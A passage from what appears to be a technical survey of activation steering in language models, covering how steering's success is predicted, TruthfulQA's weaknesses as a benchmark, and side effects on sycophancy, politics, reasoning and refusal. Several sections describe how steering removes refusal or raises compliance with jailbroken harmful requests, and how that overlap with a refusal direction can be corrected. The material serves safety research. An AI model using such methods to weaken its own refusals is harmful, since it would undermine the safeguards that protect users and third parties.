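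Even with a clean separation, steering may fail if the layer is wrong. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts on whether they were present at a layer in any form, and separately on whether they lined up with the model's output there. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, all five factual families were present but had an output score of zero, and difference-of-means steering failed. Output scores from Gemma also predicted steering in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Steering counted as successful if it raised the probability of one particular answer token, a narrower aim than making a model truthful.

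### Why single inputs stay unpredictable

Gao and colleagues doubt that any of these measures can predict what steering will do to a given prompt, because in their cylindrical account the effect of a steering vector's off-axis part is unpredictable. The axis is the ideal change for a prompt, the vector from its current hidden state to one that fluently expresses the target concept. It is the sum of contributions from several overlapping concepts, whose off-axis parts cancel. The steering vector's off-axis part helps if it favours the target concept and hinders if it favours the others.

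The axis alone does not determine whether an error in the steering vector points toward the target concept or a competing one. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the ideal change is (2, 0). It could be the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from the competing one, or the two contributions could be swapped. A steering vector of (2, 0.5) has an error of (0, 0.5), which points toward the target concept in the first case and toward the competing one in the second.

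Gao and colleagues cite evidence that separation does not always predict steering, and present their theory as a replacement for using separation as a predictor. The two approaches are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the signal-to-noise ratio predicts an average over a dataset, which can be predictable even if results on individual prompts are not. Their theory does not show that all the observed variation is unavoidable. The letter biases that Tan and colleagues found, for example, are systematic and measurable.

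### TruthfulQA as evidence

The case for truthfulness steering relies too heavily on TruthfulQA. Many of the benchmark's questions are based on myths, so a model can do well just by learning to contradict the premise.

In Wang and Veitch's experiments, a trained edit at one attention head produced nearly the best available answers on held-out questions. Such a small edit seems unlikely to have taught the model the facts behind hundreds of misconceptions. It may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, or taught it the style of TruthfulQA answers. Splitting the benchmark into halves cannot distinguish these explanations, because both halves share that style. Testing on questions with true premises would help, since a model that had learned a habit of contradiction would answer them worse.

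Contamination is a further risk because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so any model trained on later web text may have seen them. Comparing a model with and without steering removes part of the problem, since leaked answers raise both scores. But steering could also make the model more likely to repeat reference answers it has memorised, which would look the same as better recall. Testing on new questions about misconceptions, written after the model's training data ends, would avoid this.

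The scores also depend too much on the scoring method to show where current models stand. Cho and colleagues reported in 2026 that unsteered Llama 3.1 8B got 63% of free-form answers wrong, as scored by a word-overlap rule. The 2023 model LLaMA-7B gave untruthful answers 68% of the time, according to a fine-tuned judge that no longer exists. The difference between the two figures can't be taken as evidence of progress because they were measured differently.

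TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so accuracy measured on it is imprecise. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and it is larger when papers test on only a held-out half or fifth of the benchmark, as many do. To judge whether a gain of two or three points is real, researchers need to count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

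### What success shows about the hypothesis

Even if a vector passes all of these tests, that does not establish that the model represents truthfulness along that direction. In 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* raised the same problem in research on stored facts. A successful edit at some location does not show that the location was necessary or that it was the best place to edit, as Wang and Veitch's random heads illustrate.

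*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the corresponding argument about directions. For a small strength, steering with $v$ changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slopes of all the logits at the current hidden state. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

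Both vectors have the same effect on the output, although they can point in very different directions. Any multiple of $v_0$ would also work in its place, so infinitely many vectors have this effect, and no test of the model's behaviour can identify the "real" one.

The paper tested this on five traits, including truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random unit vector at right angles to the steering vector changed trait scores by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, and truthfulness scores by about 0.09 in both models. The cosine between the difference of means and the first principal component ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

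The proof has two gaps. First, $J$ changes with the prompt at a middle layer, so $v_0$ must have no effect on any prompt the operator cares about, and the proof does not show that such a vector exists. Second, an exact $v_0$ may not exist, because a model has far more logits than hidden dimensions. The paper relies on the effective rank of $J$ being lower than the number of dimensions, which gives vectors with nearly the same effect.

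The experiments are also weaker than they sound. If the steering vector has a length of 10, adding a unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect little to change. Two vectors with no effect would also count as equivalent, so the comparison between methods needs evidence that each vector changed the trait. When two vectors that point in largely opposite directions have the same effect on sentiment, the first thing to check is whether either has any effect at all.

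A weaker form of the conclusion still holds, because researchers usually measure far fewer than all the logits. In the earlier example at the last layer, the gender log-odds depended on the dot product with (1, 2). The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (2.6, −0.2) are 57 degrees apart, but both change the log-odds by 2.2 per unit of strength, so an experimenter who measured only "queen" against "king" could not tell them apart.

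The best reply is to measure more behaviours on more varied prompts, which rules out candidates. The two vectors in that example differ in their effect on capitalisation, where the first changes the log-odds by 0 and the second by 11. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general point in terms of causal inference. They argue that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the evidence cannot separate, and that a researcher should claim only the class, not any one explanation in it. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately. Data in which one changes without the other makes the class smaller.

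They add that an intervention may change refusal under the tested conditions without acting on *the* refusal mechanism or working against a new jailbreak.

It therefore helps to distinguish a control handle, which is any change to the hidden state that reliably produces the behaviour, from a represented concept, which the model itself encodes and uses. Earlier results show that either can exist without the other. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text steered judgements of truth quite well, and Jayabahu's direction for the true bit was perfectly readable but barely changed the answers.

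An operator who only wants fewer false answers may be content with any vector that reduces them, even if the model doesn't use that direction to represent truth. But a vector that works by changing answer length or adding a sceptical tone will fail in new settings where those no longer correlate with truth. A direction that the model does use to represent truth is more likely to keep working there.

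Transfer is therefore the most informative evidence about the linear representation hypothesis. Tan and colleagues point out that success on familiar prompts shows only local linearity, which any smooth function has for small enough changes. The hypothesis is stronger because it requires one direction to work across the whole space. Their results under changed prompts support the hypothesis for some behaviours and count against it for others.

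### A worked check

Suppose a researcher chooses a truthfulness vector, its layer and its strength using separate data, then tests the vector on 100 new two-option questions. The correct answer is A for half of them and B for the other half. The numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern that Tan and colleagues describe.

| Correct answer | Average change in log-odds of the truth | Questions moved the wrong way | Right before | Corrected | Made wrong | Right after |
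|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 questions) | +2.0 | 3 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| B (50 questions) | −0.6 | 34 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| All 100 | +0.7 | 37 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 52 |

The bottom row would be a respectable result. Accuracy rises from 40% to 52%, and 20 of the 28 answers that changed did so for the better. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

The researcher should then look at each question's log-odds. Steering shifted 37 of the 100 questions toward the wrong answer, although only 8 of them changed from right to wrong. The other 29 would be at risk under stronger steering or a less favourable prompt.

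Splitting the questions by whether the correct answer is A or B explains most of this. Suppose the vector adds $t$ to the log-odds of the truth and $l$ to those of answer A. Then $t + l = 2.0$ when A is correct and $t - l = -0.6$ when B is correct, so $t = 0.7$ and $l = 1.3$. The vector pushes almost twice as strongly toward A as toward the truth. The push toward A cancels in the average because A and B are correct equally often, but it would not cancel for a user whose correct answers are mostly B.

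Next, the model should answer the same questions in its own words, and a judge who does not know which answers are steered should score them for both truthfulness and informativeness. Without multiple-choice letters for the model to favour, any remaining improvement is better evidence of truthfulness. The researcher should repeat this test with a carefully written prompt in place of the vector, with a random vector that disturbs the model equally, and with a different system prompt. If the prompt alone corrects as many answers and makes fewer correct ones wrong, the operator has no reason to steer.

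## Measuring what else changes

Steering that makes a model more truthful can also make it more sycophantic or shift its political answers, and a truthfulness benchmark would not detect either change. The KL limit described earlier is only a rough safeguard, because KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved but not which behaviours have changed. Researchers have to look for side effects by testing behaviours that nobody meant to change.

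### Five methods on 18 datasets

The broadest test of this kind is *SteeringSafety*. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, Siu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them on 18 datasets. These cover nine areas: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, epistemic integrity (which includes TruthfulQA), and normative judgement (morality and politics). Intrinsic hallucination means failing to stick to a document in the prompt, and extrinsic hallucination means making an unsupported claim about the world.

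They steered each model toward five targets. Four were reductions in the two kinds of hallucination and the two kinds of bias. The fifth was the removal of refusal, which they included to measure how easily the model's safeguards fail. They compared five methods:

| Method | Direction | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Difference of means | Projects the direction out at every layer |
| Affine editing | Difference of means | Sets the readout to the average of the negative examples, at one layer |
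| Contrastive activation addition | Difference of means from A/B questions | Adds the direction at one layer, after the instruction |
| Principal component | First principal component of the hidden states | Adds the direction at one layer, on all tokens |
| LAT | First principal component of differences between random pairs | Adds a direction at each of several layers |

### Effectiveness and entanglement

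Let $y_d$ be the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $y_d'$ its score after steering. Effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieves on the $n$ target datasets:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d \in \text{target}} \frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}.$$

Entanglement is the typical size of the change on the $m$ datasets outside the target area:

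$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d \in \text{other}} (y_d' - y_d)^2}.$$

Suppose an operator steers against hallucination, and the score on the one target dataset rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Effectiveness is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The other scores change as follows:

| Other dataset | Before | After | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sycophantic | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0144 |
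| Morality | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Unbiased | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The squared changes sum to 0.0169. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives an entanglement of 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. The simple average of the changes is only −2.75 points, because the gain in morality offsets part of the losses. Squaring prevents this offsetting and gives large changes more weight, so sycophancy accounts for 85% of the sum of squares.

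Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, which gives 3.8 here. This ratio can mislead because only effectiveness is adjusted for the starting score. If the target score had risen from 0.96 to 0.97, effectiveness would still be 0.25 and the ratio still 3.8, although the gain would be one point instead of ten. In bias steering, for example, LAT had ratios above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, but no method closed as much as 20% of the gap in any model. The models already scored well on bias, so even those gains were small in absolute terms.

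### What moved and what didn't

Steering was by far most effective at removing refusal, where projection and affine editing closed more than half of the gap in Llama and Qwen. Hallucination was much harder to steer. Extrinsic hallucination hardly responded in Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, contrastive activation addition and the principal component improved accuracy by roughly 50% relative to its baseline, but only to about 11% of the validation questions. For hallucination as a whole, 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model had a ratio below 1, and four of the five methods made Gemma worse on average.

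The side effects were largest for social behaviours, where the worst drop was 76%, and for normative judgement. Removing refusal lowered morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. For intrinsic hallucination, Gemma's answers moved left and Llama's moved right, so the concept of hallucination itself does not seem to cause the shift.

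Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, and a GPT-4o judge scored the answers. Siu and colleagues recommend reading those results as trends. On the political questions, about two thirds of Llama's steered answers were not one of the permitted options. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two options, so the political shifts show which option the model favoured, not necessarily what it would have written.

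Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case. But the models had to answer the main reasoning questions with a single token, so a model that would have lost track of its reasoning halfway through a long solution could still pass. In a separate test on 180 questions about long documents, the largest change was 6.1 points, or 11 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance.

A side effect can also be an improvement. Siu and colleagues found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change, excluding politics, where neither direction counts as better. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, so they were larger as well as more common. Most of that sum came from removing refusal, which is itself a harmful intervention, but side effects were also mostly harmful when the aim was to reduce hallucination or bias.

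Steering Llama toward better moral judgement raised its score by up to 21.2%. Two of the methods also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but they worsened extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias.

They compared steering with the KL limit, steering without it, and conditional steering without it. Removing the limit often made steering more effective but had much larger side effects. Conditional steering was just as effective at removing refusal, with side effects close to those of steering with the limit. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement. But conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination left Llama partly jailbroken, far more explicitly biased and less moral. An operator can use a condition to steer fewer prompts, but it can't remove unwanted effects on the prompts that meet it.

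### Unrelated traits and harmful requests

A change in refusal is the most worrying of these side effects, because an operator may have no reason to check for it. Researchers steer many traits besides truthfulness and refusal. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) steers sycophancy, toxicity and the tendency to hallucinate, according to *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested whether vectors for traits other than refusal affect compliance with harmful requests. It applied contrastive activation addition to six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, compliance usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests also contained a simple jailbreak, some vectors raised compliance by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up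 to 50.

The traits' names predicted these effects poorly. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models more compliant, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them less compliant. The cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effects much better. Under one type of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. The exact percentage is uncertain because the reported statistics imply that there were only about nine vectors per model. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised compliance. A vector that pointed along it lowered compliance and also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

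Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector removes the overlap between them. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this, the average change in compliance shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. The strong correlation therefore doesn't mean that most of the effect comes from this one direction. As described earlier, models may have several refusal directions, and a vector that opposes one may oppose others too. Later layers could also reintroduce the part that the projection removed.

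### Learning which part to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, replaced the standard refusal direction with one learned for the purpose. Their method projects a unit vector $r$ out of the steering vector. It chooses $r$ by solving

$$\min_r\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le 0.$$

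The safety loss rises when steering makes words that often begin a refusal, such as "cannot", less likely on harmful prompts. The effect loss is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with the corrected vector and with the original one, on prompts that call for the steered trait. The last loss rises when the corrected vector makes refusal words more likely on harmless prompts. During training, the method increases the weight on a constraint while the vector violates it and reduces the weight once the vector satisfies it.

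Li and Kasneci tested this on vectors for three traits, including power-seeking, with plain harmful requests and six types of jailbreak. The first four rows of the table give the average percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
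| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Share of the intended effect kept | 105% | 88% | 113% |

Removing the learned direction brought compliance close to the unsteered level in Llama and below it in both Qwen models. The correction also worked for three types of jailbreak that were not in the training data. False refusals of ordinary instructions did not increase, and the false refusal rate on XSTest was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

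In the Qwen models, the corrected vector made the model refuse more harmful requests than it did without steering. The safety loss rewards this extra refusal, and the constraints limit it, as a test on one Llama vector shows. With both constraints, compliance with harmful requests was 1.6 points above the unsteered level. Without them, it fell slightly below that level, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the model lost the steered trait.

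Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's harm to safety can be separated from its intended effect. That holds fairly well for these three traits, which they chose because they were the easiest to steer. But when they removed two learned directions from a power-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance fell a little further while the intended effect shrank by more than half. The repair also needs its own training data and optimisation for each vector, so steering loses some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

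### Forecasting side effects

Predicting side effects before steering would take less work than measuring them afterwards. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, first measured how 67 behaviours affect one another in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The behaviours ranged from concision and explanation depth to the detection of harmful intent. They computed a difference-of-means steering vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

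The study applied every vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of vector and behaviour, the study fitted a line to the scores against steering strength.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects depend on the direction used.

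#### Why similarity is a poor guide

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors poorly predicts whether steering toward one behaviour will also change the other. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of its variants explained 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects may not be. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Only 18 to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways had opposite signs, though, so asymmetry can't be the only reason for the poor predictions.

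Their own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It uses a steering vector $v_i$ for the behaviour the operator wants to change and a linear probe $r_j$ for the one that might change with it. A matrix $W$, fitted to ordinary answers, predicts how a change at the steering layer will look four or five layers later. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

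In two dimensions, suppose the steering vector and the probe for thoroughness are both (1, 0), and those for disclosing uncertainty are both (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is zero, which suggests no side effects. But suppose the layers between the steering vector and the probes turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then raises the uncertainty readout by 0.5, and steering toward disclosing uncertainty lowers the thoroughness readout by 0.5.

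Among the 10% of side effects that the method ranked as largest, it predicted the correct sign in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was less useful for predicting size. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by how much they usually change identified the largest effects better than the method did. However, that ranking requires earlier steering experiments, which the method does not need.

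The method can therefore help an operator decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests. Its predicted rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, while measurements repeated on different prompts correlated with the originals at 0.79 to 0.91. The measurements also depend on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours.

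#### Conflicting results on refusal

Ong and colleagues also found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal, which seems to contradict the result of Li, Fastowski and colleagues. Both groups tested Qwen 2.5 7B, so a difference in models doesn't fully explain this, but their measurements differed more. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found the clearest correlation on harmful requests with a jailbreak, where a small push can decide whether the model refuses. Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline or harmful requests. On the others, the model had little reason to refuse with or without steering.

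A strong overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a warning, but a small overlap does not prove that the steered model is safe. Testing the model on harmful requests is the only reliable check.

### Superposition as a possible cause

Siu and colleagues suggest that entanglement may come from superposition, in which a model stores concepts along overlapping directions. Different models may arrange their concepts differently, which could explain why the same kind of steering moved political answers left in one model and right in another.

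Superposition is only a hypothesis for the side effects in *SteeringSafety*. To confirm it, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and show that the steering vector acts on them, which nobody has done for these effects. Side effects could also arise without superposition if the vector carries a confound from its training examples, or if later layers link two concepts that the model stores separately.

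The forecasting results suggest a broader cause as well. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. It ranges from answers that show more initiative and explain more to answers that are terse. In ordinary answers, the strongest pattern explains at most 10% of the variation, so steering itself seems to push answers along this line. Many accidental overlaps between unrelated features would more likely produce scattered effects. However, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern, so it cannot explain all of them.

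### Losses in general ability

The small changes in reasoning in *SteeringSafety* came from moderate steering under a KL limit. Stronger steering can do much more damage. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, adding a vector strongly enough to steer Gemma 2 9B successfully on 30 to 40% of prompts lowered its performance on general benchmarks by 10 to 20%. Rotating the hidden state in a fixed plane preserved performance but succeeded on fewer than 10% of prompts. Comparisons of damage are therefore fair only between methods with equal success rates, because a method can look harmless when it barely steers the model.

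The paper defines collateral damage as the average squared change along directions other than the target. If steering moves a hidden state from $h$ to $x$, the damage is

$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h),$$

where the method estimates $\Sigma$ from ordinary text, as the average of $hh^\top$. Suppose $\Sigma$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A unit step along the first axis then costs 100 and a unit step along the second costs 1, because the model uses the first axis far more. Among all hidden states of the same length with the required cosine to the target direction, the method picks the one with the least damage. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, so it seems to capture much of what goes wrong.

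Steering fewer tokens is another way to limit the loss. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B toward honesty and toward compassion, under system prompts that asked for the opposite. They compared a fixed addition to every token with two methods that steer only some tokens, both from the earlier honesty experiments: reflection across a probe's boundary and a shift to a fixed level. All three methods restored much of the missing honesty or compassion. The fixed addition reduced general ability the most, as measured by MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers. Reflection preserved ability best, and the shift to a fixed level did nearly as well, except when steering Llama toward honesty.

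They also tested conversations of five and ten turns, in which a second copy of the model played the user. With the fixed addition, the steered model often repeated itself, both within an answer and from one turn to the next. The selective methods caused much less repetition. A judge who sees one answer at a time cannot notice sentences repeated from earlier turns, so tests on single answers probably underestimate the damage.

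### Steering several goals at once

An operator may want a model to be truthful, safe and not overcautious at the same time. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (2024), Xiao, Wan and colleagues tried to get Llama 2 13B Chat to correct false premises, decline to state personal preferences on matters such as politics, and answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. They tried two simple ways of combining the three goals: averaging their directions, and computing one direction from all the data together.

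They also steered selected attention heads for each goal separately. To find these heads, they ran the model on a prompt and on a version with a minimal change, such as "stop" a computer process instead of "kill" it, that should produce the opposite response. They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's answer changed. Unlike probe accuracy, this tests whether the head affects the output.

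At each chosen head, the method maps the outputs typical of the unwanted behaviour onto those typical of the wanted one:

$$x' = \Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}(x - \mu_-) + \mu_+,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each group. This matches the spread of the wanted group as well as its average. In one dimension, if the unwanted outputs have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the wanted ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, an output of 0 becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

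The table gives success rates on the three goals and accuracy on MMLU, all in percent:

| Method | False premise corrected | Preference withheld | Harmless question answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.6 | 10.8 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| One goal at a time, layer directions | 90.4 | 39.2 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| One goal at a time, selected heads | 89.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 | 51.4 |
| All goals, averaged direction | 72.6 | 5.0 | 61.0 | 51.4 |
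| All goals, direction from merged data | 71.1 | 10.0 | 63.0 | 51.4 |
| All goals, selected heads | 86.1 | 53.8 | 88.5 | 50.8 |

Each layer direction worked well alone, but both combinations did worse than no steering on every goal. One of these differences, 10.0% versus 10.8% on the preference questions, is negligible because it amounts to one answer out of 120. The directions may partly cancel, because withholding a preference requires more refusal and answering harmless questions requires less. But cancellation alone would leave the model near its unsteered scores, not below them. Xiao and colleagues think the combined directions lose their meaning and interfere with all three tasks.

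Steering selected heads kept most of the gains. This fits the small overlap between the sets of heads. The sets for preferences and harmless questions shared 14% of their heads, and the set for the false-premise task shared only 4% with the other two. Scores fell by about two points on MMLU and on a test of common sense. The refusal rate for plainly harmful instructions fell from 99.4% to 98.3%.

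They also fine-tuned the model on the same small set of examples. The fine-tuned model did no better than the unsteered model on any goal, and its score fell from 39.4% to 12.9% on a separate test of robustness and from 100% to 36.4% on a separate test of privacy. Changing the weights can therefore have larger side effects than steering. But fine-tuning was at a disadvantage with so few examples, and it did far better than steering in Wang and Veitch's experiment on TruthfulQA.
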